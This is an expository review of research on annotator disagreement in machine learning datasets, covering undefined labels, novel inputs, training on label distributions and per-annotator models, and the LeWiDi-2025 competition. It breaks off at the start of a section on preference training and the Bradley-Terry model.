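Wang and Aitchison wanted to explain why certain methods of detecting novel inputs work. Researchers who favor Bayesian methods usually look for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data near an input. Several successful detectors instead rely on aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even with unlimited data, and it is not obvious why this should reveal novelty. Wang and Aitchison argue that annotators' answers about the radio have aleatoric uncertainty. Annotators know how much a radio resembles a cat, but the question they are asked makes no sense, so they choose at random, and more data would not make their answers predictable.

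The first test of the idea used artificial data, with 2,000 points in each of two classes. A classifier trained only on these points was confident almost everywhere, including far from any training point, and treated labels as undefined only in a narrow strip along the boundary between the classes. Adding 2,000 points with undefined labels to the training data made it confident only near the two classes.

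The makers of CIFAR-10 had not kept the photographs they excluded, so the researchers substituted shrunken ImageNet photographs with the labels removed. They trained a network to estimate p_y for a single annotator, so that ten imaginary annotators would probably agree about a CIFAR-10 photograph and disagree about an ImageNet one.

They then measured how often the network was more uncertain about a random outlier than about a random CIFAR-10 photograph. The figure was 100 percent for random noise and computer-generated blobs, 95 percent for photographs of textures, and 97 percent for house numbers. Two comparison methods scored between 88 and 96 percent on the same outliers. The task was harder with CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. To catch 95 percent of the textures, the network had to wrongly flag 58 percent of the CIFAR-100 photographs.

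These were good scores in 2021, but they can't show that the network had learned to recognize undefined labels. Noise, blobs, textures and house numbers are all unlike CIFAR-10 photographs, and none belongs to a CIFAR-10 category, so a network that had learned only to detect novelty would score just as well. To distinguish these two abilities, the test would have needed novel images with clear labels, or familiar-looking images that annotators disagree about.

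Another problem is that the substitute images come from ImageNet, which contains many photographs that fit CIFAR-10's categories. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) reports that another dataset, CINIC-10, contains 210,000 of them. Wang and Aitchison do not mention removing such photographs, so their network was probably trained to treat some clear pictures of airplanes and ships as having no defined label.

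### Is all disagreement due to undefined labels?

The curation model assumes that competent annotators always agree when a label is defined. That is false for many tasks, including the radiologists' diagnoses. Under the model, the label for any scan the radiologists disagreed about would count as undefined.

Wang and Aitchison recognize the difference in principle. They contrast their problem with that of a medical system that passes difficult scans to a human expert. A difficult scan has a right answer for the expert to find, whereas no expert could say whether a radio is a cat or a dog. But their formula uses only the label probabilities, so it gives the same result for a radio and for a scan on which doctors are evenly divided.

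Slips would also cause many exclusions. If annotators press the wrong key on one image in twenty, p is 0.95 even for a clear photograph of a cat, and ten annotators will exclude it 40 percent of the time. Lasting differences of outlook have the same effect. If 90 percent of people always call a remark toxic and 10 percent never do, ten randomly chosen annotators will exclude it 65 percent of the time, whether or not the coding rule settles its label.

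The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Annotators who face a meaningless question may not choose at random. If they all click the first button to get past it, they will all label the radio a cat, and curators will keep the radio and treat its label as defined.

The model is therefore more useful as a description of what curation does to a dataset than as a theory of undefined labels.

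### Tests without contested items

Developers usually screen their data before splitting it into a training set and a test set. Suppose a developer keeps only the comments on which all ten annotators agreed, and her toxicity filter then matches 98 percent of the gold labels in the test set. The "head examined" comment is in neither set, but the filter still has to label similar remarks when readers post them on the site. It could call all of them toxic, call none of them toxic, or change its answer when someone adds an exclamation mark, and still score 98 percent on the test set.

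The effect of leaving out disputed examples depends on how many are left out. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) had five people label each pair of sentences in the evaluation data of MultiNLI. No label got three votes on 1.8 percent of the pairs, which they released but advised against using in standard evaluations. Leaving out so few pairs can hardly change a model's overall score. But their rule was lenient, since it kept every pair on which annotators had split three to two. All five annotators agreed on 58 percent of the pairs, so requiring unanimity would have removed more than 40 percent.

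Image datasets often lose their difficult cases earlier, when their makers choose the photographs. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 to study human uncertainty partly because it includes images near the boundaries between categories, unlike datasets that contain only clear examples. They collected 511,400 labels from 2,571 people, about 51 per image, and released them as CIFAR-10H. Even there, few images are contested. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scored each image by how far annotators departed from its original label. More than 80 percent of the images scored below 0.1, meaning nearly everyone gave the original label, and only about 2 percent scored above 0.7.

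Removing contested examples from the training data also affects which inputs are novel. If the developer removes every contested comment, any contested comment her filter later receives is of a kind absent from its training data. She may then notice that people often disagree about the filter's novel inputs, but she has produced some of that correlation herself. The connection is loose, because a contested comment may have almost the same wording as an uncontested one. Developers sometimes remove contested judgements of AI answers too.

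### Texts that are new to a model

To test whether people disagree more about novel inputs, we need to measure agreement on both familiar and novel ones. MultiNLI has such measurements for text. Its annotators read pairs of sentences and chose among the same three labels as VariErr's (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither). The first sentences come from ten genres, and Williams and colleagues put only five in the training set. The other five, including fundraising letters and the official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, appear only in the evaluation data.

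Annotators did not disagree more about the held-out genres. On average, their individual labels matched the gold label 88.4 percent of the time in the five training genres and 89.0 percent in the five held-out genres.

The held-out genres may not have been very novel, because the best model scored about 72 percent on both halves. SNLI, an older dataset of photograph captions with the same three labels, was a bigger change. A model trained on MultiNLI scored 61 percent on SNLI, while the same type of model scored 87 percent when trained on SNLI itself. Yet people agreed about the captions about as well as they did about MultiNLI's text, with annotators matching the gold labels 89.0 percent of the time on SNLI and 88.7 percent on MultiNLI.

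This is reasonable evidence that novelty to a model is a poor guide to disagreement among people, but it doesn't show much about inputs that are strange to people. Letters, conversations and captions are ordinary reading, and Williams and colleagues avoided genres too difficult for untrained annotators. The pairs were also designed to be clear. For each first sentence, writers had to produce a second sentence that was definitely correct given the first, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect.

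Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, tried to test people under the same conditions as a model. They gave annotators instructions and a few examples from one dataset, such as film reviews, then asked them to label items from another dataset that used the same type of label, such as product reviews. They did this with 1,000 items from each of 15 datasets. The average agreement score was 0.857, and the annotators matched the datasets' existing labels 81.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for the best model.

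We can't tell from an agreement of 0.857 on unfamiliar material how much novelty affected agreement, if at all, without knowing how well the same annotators agreed on the original datasets. Yang and colleagues also set a minimum level of agreement for each task after a trial phase, which may have raised the average, and most items had only two annotators.

Most research on novel inputs studies how well models perform on them and doesn't measure human disagreement. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies a related gap in research on calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It reviews several studies of how calibration changes when the inputs change, and notes that none of them considers a change in the distribution of people's labels.

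### Images that models get wrong

A model's mistakes may also point to inputs that people find unclear. To find new mistakes, Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, generated images from photographs of house numbers and scans of handwritten digits. They used a neural network to compress each original into a short list of numbers, changed the numbers slightly, and turned them back into an image. They kept the images that a classifier seemed to get wrong and grouped similar ones together. One group was thin 6s that the classifier labeled as 1s.

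Five crowd workers labelled each image. If most of the workers' labels for a group of images differed from the classifier's, Slack and colleagues called the group a misclassification region. Otherwise, the classifier was probably right. The table gives the average share of workers who chose the most popular label, with the standard error.

| | Misclassification regions | Other generated images |
|---|---|---|
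| Handwritten digits | 78.9% (± 5.4) | 87.2% (± 3.2) |
| House numbers | 66.6% (± 8.4) | 83.2% (± 4.1) |

Slack and colleagues conclude that the misclassified images tend to be more ambiguous. The difference has the same direction in both datasets, but it is about 1.3 times its standard error for the digits and 1.8 times for the house numbers, so either result could be due to chance.

Slack and colleagues generated both groups of images in the same way, so both were new to the classifier. The groups differ in whether the classifier got them wrong, so comparing them also doesn't show whether people disagree more about novel images than familiar ones. At most, the result suggests that some inputs are difficult for both people and models.

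Slack and colleagues let workers answer "None of the above" but discarded those answers, which was sensible because they wanted correct labels for retraining the classifier. But "None of the above" is the natural answer for an image with no correct label, so the agreement figures leave out the answers that would be most useful here. Some of the images may well have had no correct label. We can ask what digit a person meant to write when their handwriting is unclear, but nobody wrote the generated digits, so no intention would settle the label of one that was halfway between a 6 and a 1.

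### Distorted images

Distorted photographs are unusual inputs for people as well as for models. Xu and colleagues analyzed an existing experiment in which people sorted photographs into 16 categories after the photographs had been blurred, faded, covered in noise or altered in other ways. Four people sorted photographs for each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength. People were significantly less accurate than on undistorted photographs in nearly all the combinations, and no better than chance in 11.

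Xu and colleagues measured error consistency, which is high when two people fail on the same images. It was much lower at the most extreme distortions than at mild or strong ones. When two people were both wrong about an image, they also chose the same wrong category less often as the distortion became more severe. People apparently made different guesses when they could see almost nothing.

At milder levels, however, error consistency rose slightly as accuracy fell for two types of distortion, because people began to fail on the same photographs. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) similarly reports that 90 observers in a set of experiments on distorted images largely agreed about which images were easy and which were difficult. Distortion therefore creates difficulties that people share, as long as it doesn't destroy the image.

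All of these photographs had defined labels, since a photograph of a bicycle covered in noise is still a photograph of a bicycle, and the researchers knew what each one showed. The guesses at extreme distortion are therefore a clear case of people disagreeing because they lack information. But a curator who applied Wang and Aitchison's model would exclude these photographs as undefined.

The experiment can't show whether people disagree because an image is strange or because it is hard to make out, since Xu and colleagues define novelty for people by difficulty. Their score for a distortion is the drop in people's accuracy (on a logit scale) divided by how much accuracy normally varies on undistorted photographs. This suits their purpose of comparing people with models at matched levels of difficulty, but it means that an image can't count as both novel and easy.

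ImageNet-16H has the same limitation. It consists of 1,200 photographs with about six human labels each (*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, 2025). *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that the dataset's makers added noise at four levels to make the task harder. More noise makes the photographs both less like ordinary ones and harder to recognize.

CIFAR-10H can't show whether people disagree more about unfamiliar images, because its 51 labels per image cover only the original test photographs. Peterson and colleagues tested models on increasingly unfamiliar images, but they scored the models against labels derived from ImageNet's categories. In the most unfamiliar set, ibexes and gazelles counted as deer and zebras counted as horses, though none of these labels is strictly correct. If 51 people had labeled a gazelle using only CIFAR-10's ten categories, they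 might have agreed on "deer" as the closest option, or they might have split.

### Unfamiliar fruits and old comments

There is little evidence about things that people themselves have rarely encountered. In *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020) mention rarely seen fruits such as the sweetsop among the concepts on which two annotators disagreed. The annotators were deciding whether the sweetsop is at the "basic level", the level of detail at which people most easily recognize and name things, not whether it is a fruit. "Apple" is at the basic level, while "fruit" is too general and "Granny Smith" too specific.

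The two annotators, who also co-wrote the paper, disagreed on 65 of 518 concepts, including familiar ones such as raisins, prunes and berries. They agreed more about fruits (a kappa of 0.78) than about tools (0.73) or musical instruments (0.64). Hollink and colleagues do not compare rare concepts with common ones, so the sweetsop is only anecdotal evidence.

The annotators could look concepts up in Wikipedia and search for pictures, so they probably had enough facts about sweetsops. In a few hard cases they would have preferred not to choose, and Hollink and colleagues suggest that the theory of basic levels may not apply to some concepts. The correct label depends on the level at which people most easily name a thing, and if people hardly ever name a fruit, there may be no such level. Unfamiliarity might then leave the label undefined.

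New slang could similarly increase disagreement in toxicity data. If a word appeared last month, annotators may not know what it means, or its users may not yet have settled how insulting it is. Measuring this would require comparing comments from before and after the word appeared. Dutta and colleagues compared labels collected in 2017, 2022 and 2023, but only the annotators changed between those years. All the comments came from Civil Comments.

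Dutta and colleagues measured how well two pools of annotators agreed with each other, relative to how well each pool agreed internally. A score of 1 means that people from different pools agree about as well as people from the same pool. The 2023 specialists scored 0.73 and 0.85 with the 2017 annotators, but only 0.19 and 0.42 with the 2022 control pool. If standards had drifted steadily over time, the specialists should have been closer to the more recent pool. They infer that annotators' backgrounds mattered more than the date. In studies of new slang, a change of annotators between two years could therefore easily hide or imitate an effect of the new words.

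### How to separate novelty from difficulty

None of these studies separates the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. MultiNLI's held-out genres were new to models but not to people, distorting the photographs made them both stranger and harder to recognize, and Slack and colleagues compared images a classifier got wrong with images it got right. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to vary novelty and difficulty one at a time, holding the other fixed.

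To tell whether people disagree about images because they are difficult or because they are unusual, a researcher would need some images that are difficult but not unusual and others that are unusual but easy. The first kind is easy to make by cropping. *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) describes cropping CIFAR-10H photographs to as little as a quarter of their original width and height. This removes information, which makes the photographs harder to classify, but adds nothing that would make them look unusual. The second kind could be sharp photographs of a cat in a diving helmet. If people disagreed about the cropped photographs but not the unusual ones, difficulty would be the cause.

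Every photograph in that study would still have a defined label. To include inputs without one, she could use comments and a coding rule with a known gap. She would collect comments that contain new slang and write a second version of each in established words, keeping the meaning as close as she can. The rule would clearly settle half of the comments. The other half would fall into its gap, for instance because they insult a group whose members share only an opinion. One set of annotators would label the slang versions, another the plain versions, and a third the slang versions with the new words explained. She would also need to assign annotators to the sets at random, offer them the answer "the rule doesn't say", and ask them to label everything again a few weeks later.

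If annotators disagree more about the slang versions but the explanations remove the difference, they just didn't know what the slang meant. If they disagree about the comments in the gap however these are worded, and agree about the rest, the disagreement comes from the rule, not from novelty. The most interesting result would be that annotators who know what a new word means still disagree about it more than about its plain equivalent. Perhaps the word's users have not yet settled whether it is an insult, in which case a rule against insults would not settle the label either.

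## What do models learn when they are trained on disagreement?

Developers who keep every annotator's label can train a model on all the labels instead of on one gold label per example. The model can learn to predict the label distribution, for instance that 60 percent of annotators would call a comment toxic. It can also learn to predict each annotator's label, and counting those predictions gives a distribution too.

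### Training on the label distribution

A classifier gives each label a probability. During training, a loss function measures how far those probabilities are from a target, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If q_k is the share of annotators who chose label k, and p_k is the model's probability for that label, the loss on one example is

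loss = −Σ q_k log p_k

Suppose seven of ten annotators call a comment toxic. If the model predicts 70/30, its loss is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 ≈ 0.61 (with natural logarithms), the lowest value possible for this comment. If it predicts 99/1, the loss is 1.39, because the model gives almost no probability to an answer that three people chose. Majority voting changes the target to 100/0, and the order reverses:

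| Prediction (toxic/non-toxic) | Loss when the target is 70/30 | Loss when the target is the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70/30 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 99/1 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

In practice, a model trained on majority votes may not become certain of the majority label, because its prediction for a comment depends on the labels of similar comments, and those vary. Suppose 70 percent of people would call each of many similar comments toxic, and five annotators label each one. The majority will say "toxic" for about 84 percent of these comments, so the model will learn to predict "toxic" with a probability of about 84 percent. With 51 annotators per comment, the majority will say "toxic" more than 99 percent of the time. If the developer keeps only the majority vote, hiring more annotators therefore moves the model's predictions further from the real 70/30 split.

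The label distribution has a sampling problem of its own. Five annotators can't split 70/30, and the standard error of their share is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 5) ≈ 0.20

The developer will usually observe a share of 0.6 or 0.8, and about one time in six all five annotators will agree. She would need 84 annotators per comment to reduce the standard error to 0.05. These sampling errors are a bigger problem in testing than in training. In training, they go in both directions, and a model that learns from thousands of similar comments can average them out. In testing, she compares each prediction with the few labels that one comment received.

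### How much difference does the target make?

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on top of fixed, pretrained models and varied only the training target. They used sentence pairs with 100 annotators each, texts rated for politeness by about seven annotators each, and contested CIFAR-10H photographs with about 50 annotators each. They measured the gap between the prediction and the label distribution by KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy loss minus its lowest possible value. For the 99/1 prediction above, the divergence is 1.39 − 0.61 = 0.78.

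| | KL divergence, majority vote | KL divergence, label distribution | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, label distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Photographs | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Training on distributions reduced the divergence in all three datasets and did not significantly reduce accuracy in any. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32 percent, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. The reduction was 13 percent for sentence pairs and 16 percent for politeness, so the average across the three datasets is about 20 percent.

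The correlation between the models' uncertainty and annotators' disagreement on each example also rose, from 0.13 to 0.28 for sentence pairs and from 0.35 to 0.49 for photographs. Even at 0.49, the models' uncertainty accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in disagreement.

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the label distribution is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one. One of their examples is an ambiguous photograph that people might reasonably label either "cat" or "dog". Since the animal is one or the other, the distribution is the right target only if the model is meant to predict what people will say rather than identify the animal. Their argument works better for politeness, where it is less clear that a correct answer exists apart from people's judgements.

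*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared similar training targets on hate speech, abuse of chatbots, irony, and stance on controversial topics. Here too, models trained on the annotators' distributions matched them more closely on every dataset. The results for accuracy were mixed. With one of the two models, accuracy fell from 79 to 74 percent on irony and rose from 47 to 58 percent on stance.

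They also report a large improvement on hate speech, measured by a score that gives hateful and harmless posts equal weight. For their other model, this score rose from 48 to 71. But a classifier that called every post harmless would also score 48, and would have the same accuracy as their majority-vote model. The majority-vote model had apparently learned nothing about hate speech, so it was easy to beat.

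The widest comparison is by Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, who tested 14 training methods on six datasets. Two of the simplest usually did best. One was training on the label distribution. The other was to treat every label as a separate training example, so that a comment with ten labels appears ten times, seven times as toxic and three times as non-toxic. The total loss on those ten copies is

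−7 log p − 3 log(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability for "toxic". This is exactly ten times the loss on a 70/30 target. The two methods therefore push the model towards the same prediction, and differ mainly in that the second gives more weight to comments with more labels. Both did better than more elaborate methods, including some that trained the model directly on the measures used to evaluate it.

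The choice of measure can make a poor prediction look good. Kurniawan and colleagues propose a "soft accuracy", which takes the smaller of the predicted and actual shares for each label and adds these up. If annotators split 50/50 and the model predicts 20/80, soft accuracy is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The same prediction scores more than 0.9 out of 1 on an established measure based on Jensen-Shannon divergence.

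To check which measures match expert judgement, the researchers asked lawyers to compare the outputs of different training methods on real requests for legal help. A generalized version of soft accuracy did well at ranking the methods as the lawyers had, according to *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), an account by MBZUAI, the university where one of the researchers works. The test used a single private dataset, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for toxicity.

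### Predicting each annotator's label

If a model predicts only the distribution, the developer can't see who would object to a comment. To predict this, Davani and colleagues proposed a model in 2022 with a separate output, called a head, for each annotator. A shared network converts the text, which is the only input, into a list of numbers, and each head uses these to predict one annotator's label. During training, a label from annotator 3 adjusts head 3 and the shared network but not the other heads. For the "head examined" comment, a model with ten heads that predicted every annotator correctly would output six "toxic" labels.

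Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, tested a model with a separate output head for each annotator on two hate speech datasets, one with six annotators and the other with 18. It predicted the majority vote about as well as single-output models did, and the variance between its heads followed the annotators' disagreement much more closely than a single-output model's confidence did. When the model selected which annotator should label which text next, it did about as well with 30 percent of the labels as with all of them.

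The model has no head for a new annotator, so the developer has to collect labels from her and train one. Wang and Plank point out that annotators must stay available long enough to supply enough labels.

Separate heads also become impractical with thousands of annotators who each label a few texts. Xu and Jurgens describe an alternative that represents each annotator by an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. The model takes a text and one annotator's embedding and predicts that annotator's label. Annotators who label alike can end up with similar embeddings, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's. The developer could estimate a new annotator's embedding from a few of her labels. Another option is to use the average of the existing embeddings, but the model would then treat her as a typical annotator.

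Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds demographic information about the annotators. The model predicts individual votes, and the user decides who sits on the jury. Suppose it predicts that people who have been targets of online abuse would call the "head examined" comment toxic with probability 0.7, and other people with probability 0.3. On a jury of nine targets and three others, the expected number of "toxic" votes is 9 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 7.2 out of 12. With three targets and nine others, it is 4.8, so the probable verdict changes from toxic to not toxic.

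Such a model can also use demographic information to predict how someone who has never labelled anything would label an input. The prediction is likely to be poor, though, since Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting a toxicity threshold to a person's group helped much less than adjusting it to the person.

A jury has the advantage that the developer must say whose judgement counts. With a majority vote, that depends on who happened to sign up as an annotator. But the jury always returns a verdict, even when the coding rule doesn't cover the input, and choosing different jurors changes the verdict but leaves the rule incomplete.

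### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

Research teams have compared these methods in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements, or LeWiDi. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the label distribution of each item, and the other was to predict the label that each annotator gave.

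Annotators had labelled four datasets. In the first, they rated replies for sarcasm from 1 to 6. In the second, they judged whether replies in nine languages were ironic. In the third, they rated how closely the questions in a pair paraphrased each other, from −5 to 5. The fourth was the first round of VariErr, in which they decided whether one statement follows from another.

For irony and VariErr, the organizers scored predicted distributions by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and observed shares. For the two rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also considers how far apart the ratings are. If every annotator answers 6, a prediction of 5 has an error of 1 and a prediction of 1 has an error of 5. They scored individual predictions by the share of wrong labels or, on the rating scales, by the average distance from the right rating as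 a fraction of the scale.

The table gives the best score on each dataset and the score of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent distribution or label in the training data. Lower is better, and scores in different rows are not comparable.

| | Items | Annotators | Distribution: best | Distribution: baseline | Individual labels: best | Individual labels: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
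| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 18,778 | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 500 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VariErr | 500 | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

A second baseline, which predicted at random, did worse on every measure.

The best system for irony got 28.9 percent of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for predicting the same label for every annotator on every item. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made this dataset difficult. The gains were much larger for paraphrase and VariErr, where the same four people labelled the whole dataset. Those annotators had also written explanations for their labels, and the most successful systems used them. An explanation can almost reveal the label, so a toxicity filter, which gets only the comment, would have a harder task.

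The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model trained on more than 40 other datasets with recorded disagreement. To predict an annotator's label, it used as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. These examples improved the results considerably, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, however, found that nationality and ethnicity did help a smaller model. The three best systems in the distribution task all predicted individual labels first and then counted them.

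The distribution scores are hard to interpret because most items had only about five labels. Suppose 70 percent of potential annotators would call a reply ironic, and a perfect model predicts 70/30. With five labels, the observed share can get no closer than 0.6 or 0.8, so the model's Manhattan distance will average about 0.35. For a reply that divides people 90/10, it will average about 0.24. A large part of the winning distance of 0.422 for irony may therefore reflect the small panels rather than the system's mistakes.

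Manhattan distance also slightly rewards exaggerating the majority's share. With five annotators and a true split of 70/30, predicting 80/20 gives an average distance of 0.33, lower than the 0.35 for the correct prediction. Cross-entropy avoids this flaw because on average it is lowest for the true split. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance because earlier work had found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively in other ways. One team trained its model to minimize Manhattan distance directly and tied for first place in predicting the distributions for irony.

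### Whose labels do models predict badly?

Contested items and dissenting annotators are the main reason to use these methods, but models seem to perform worse on both. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) reports that the best systems in the previous competition were more accurate on items with high agreement. Zhang and Çöltekin's models also performed worse on the most polarizing texts.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make larger errors on annotators who often disagreed with others, and on annotators who had labelled fewer texts. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, withheld some of each dataset's labels, and measured how well each algorithm predicted each annotator's withheld labels.

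Prediction errors were larger for annotators who disagreed more with others. The squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement above the average, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. On a yes-or-no task, that is equivalent to 2.5 more wrong predictions per hundred. The result held across different families of algorithms. The number of texts a person had labelled made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers.

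There are two possible explanations for the poor predictions of dissenters' labels. Dissenters may have a consistent outlook that the algorithms fail to learn because the algorithms rely on what most people say. In that case, the minority whose views the method was supposed to preserve gets the worst predictions. Or some dissenters may be careless, and nobody could predict random labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, because their study is correlational and they assumed that the original datasets recorded people's real judgements. Having the same annotators label the same items again would help to distinguish the two.

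The researchers suggest that dataset makers who want accurate models should write coding rules that increase agreement. Such rules would improve the scores, but partly because there would be less disagreement to predict.

### Can a language model predict disagreement without annotators?

Collecting many labels per comment is expensive, so a developer might instead ask a language model to predict how people's labels would split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. The models had 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and were given the annotators' labelling rules.

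Researchers can ask a model what share of annotators would answer "yes", or have it answer the question ten times and count the "yes" answers. In 95 percent of comparisons, asking for the share was the better way to identify which examples divide people. Counting answers was better for predicting the majority label. A model may answer "toxic" all ten times and still estimate, if asked, that 40 percent of people would disagree.

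Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On 1,000 randomly chosen examples per dataset, neither type was clearly better. On 200 examples per dataset that sharply divided annotators, the reasoning models predicted the split more accurately than the chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. Asking the chat models to write out their reasoning first usually improved their predictions, so the problem seems to come from how developers trained the reasoning models rather than from reasoning itself.

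The test on sharply divided examples is limited. Ni and colleagues chose examples on which the minority was between a third and a half of the annotators. Always predicting a 50/50 split, without reading the text, would give an error of at most 0.17. The average error of each type of model was higher, between 0.19 and 0.29 depending on the dataset and the prompt. The test therefore mostly measures how readily a model predicts a close split, and reasoning models did so less readily.

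The researchers read some of the models' reasoning to find out why. In 85 percent of the 40 cases they examined, the reasoning models' text focused on the coding rule and presupposed that everyone would apply it the same way, while the chat models' text took people's different backgrounds into account. Focusing on the rule is reasonable if the rule settles the label and the aim is to find the right one. But a prediction of what annotators will do must also account for where they depart from the rule and for inputs where the rule doesn't determine a label.

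Much smaller models trained on thousands of human labels often predicted disagreement better than the language models did. For hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for the best small model and 0.46 for the best language model. For preferences between chatbot answers, however, the small models' predictions were almost unrelated to the actual disagreement (0.02), while the best language model reached 0.23. All the language models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

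### What does a predicted 50/50 split mean?

Suppose the developer has trained her filter on label distributions, and it predicts 50/50 for a new comment. Even if half of her annotators would call the comment toxic, she can't tell from the prediction whether they would form two confident camps or all be guessing, whether they lack a fact that would settle the label, or whether the rule has a gap. Each of these would have produced the same shares in the training data, and the loss depends only on the shares, so the model has had no opportunity to learn the difference.

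A model with a separate head for each annotator may help distinguish two camps from guessing. If half of the heads give "toxic" a probability near 1 and the rest give it a probability near 0, that suggests two camps. If every head is near 0.5, that suggests guessing, but a head will also be near 0.5 when the model was trained on too few of an annotator's labels to predict her label.

The same problem affects the distribution as a whole. Suppose the comment contains a new slang word. The model's training gives it no way to tell whether the word is a vicious insult, in which case everybody would call the comment toxic, or a friendly greeting, in which case nobody would. If both are equally likely, the expected loss from predicting "toxic" with probability p is

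−0.5 log p − 0.5 log(1 − p)

Suppose a model knows that either everyone or no one will call a comment toxic, and considers the two equally likely. Its expected loss is the same as for a comment that is certain to divide people evenly, so its best prediction is 50/50 in both cases. A predicted distribution therefore combines disagreement among people with the model's uncertainty about what people will say, and we can't separate the two from the distribution alone.

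To tell whether a 50/50 prediction reflects disagreement among people or a gap in what the model has learned, the developer could train several models and compare their predictions. If they all predict 50/50, people probably do disagree about comments like this one. If some predict 95/5 and others 5/95, the models haven't learned how people would label it. However, models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence when a comment is unlike anything in that data.

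Singh and colleagues suggest that a model which is "60% confident" about a contested example is more useful than one that is certain. But confidence in an answer is different from the share of people who would give it. Ni and colleagues imagine an example on which 60 percent of annotators choose the majority label. A model that picks that label with 100 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated if the majority vote counts as correct, but its output doesn't reflect the disagreement. A developer working with medical scans may want the confidence and have little use for the share. If a label is undefined, there is no correct answer, so only the share is meaningful.

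On a novel input, a model extrapolates the label distribution from other texts, so it can predict disagreement where there is none, as in the slang example. It can also miss real disagreement. A filter could be confident far from its training data, as one of Wang and Aitchison's classifiers was, and predict a 95/5 split for a new kind of comment that the coding rule doesn't cover and that would divide annotators evenly.

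There is very little direct evidence on how often this happens. Singh and colleagues took their training and test examples from the same datasets. Peterson and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar images but scored them against single labels. To measure the error, researchers would need dozens of new labels for each of many unfamiliar inputs.

It is also unclear how well the predictions apply to new people. Every annotator in the LeWiDi-2025 test data had also appeared in the training data, and Wang and Plank leave open whether the disagreement between their model's heads would match the disagreement in another pool of annotators. Dutta and colleagues found that their 2023 specialists agreed poorly with the 2022 pool, which gives some reason to doubt that it would. A filter trained on one pool's labels may predict a close split where another pool would mostly agree.

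Changing the coding rule also makes the predictions outdated. If the developer settles what counts as a group, the filter will keep predicting 60/40 for the "head examined" comment until she collects new labels and retrains it.

These limits matter because the most natural use of a predicted distribution is probably to decide what a person should check. If the developer sends a moderator every comment with a predicted split closer than 70/30, the moderator will see many of the familiar disputes, along with some comments whose predicted split is close only because the filter handles them poorly. But the moderator won't see a new kind of comment if the filter confidently predicts a 95/5 split for it.

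## What does preference training do when people disagree about the better answer?

Chatbot developers also rely on annotators, but usually ask them to compare answers rather than label comments. Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. A chatbot writes two answers, one of 53 words and one of 356, and the developer asks ten annotators which is better. Six choose the short answer and four the long one. Preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses choices like these to change how the chatbot answers.

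### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The training has three steps:

1. Annotators make preference comparisons. Each annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer.
2. The developer trains a reward model on the comparisons. This is usually a language model modified to output a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

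Annotators choose between answers without scoring them, so the second step needs a way to turn choices into scores. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two answers have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

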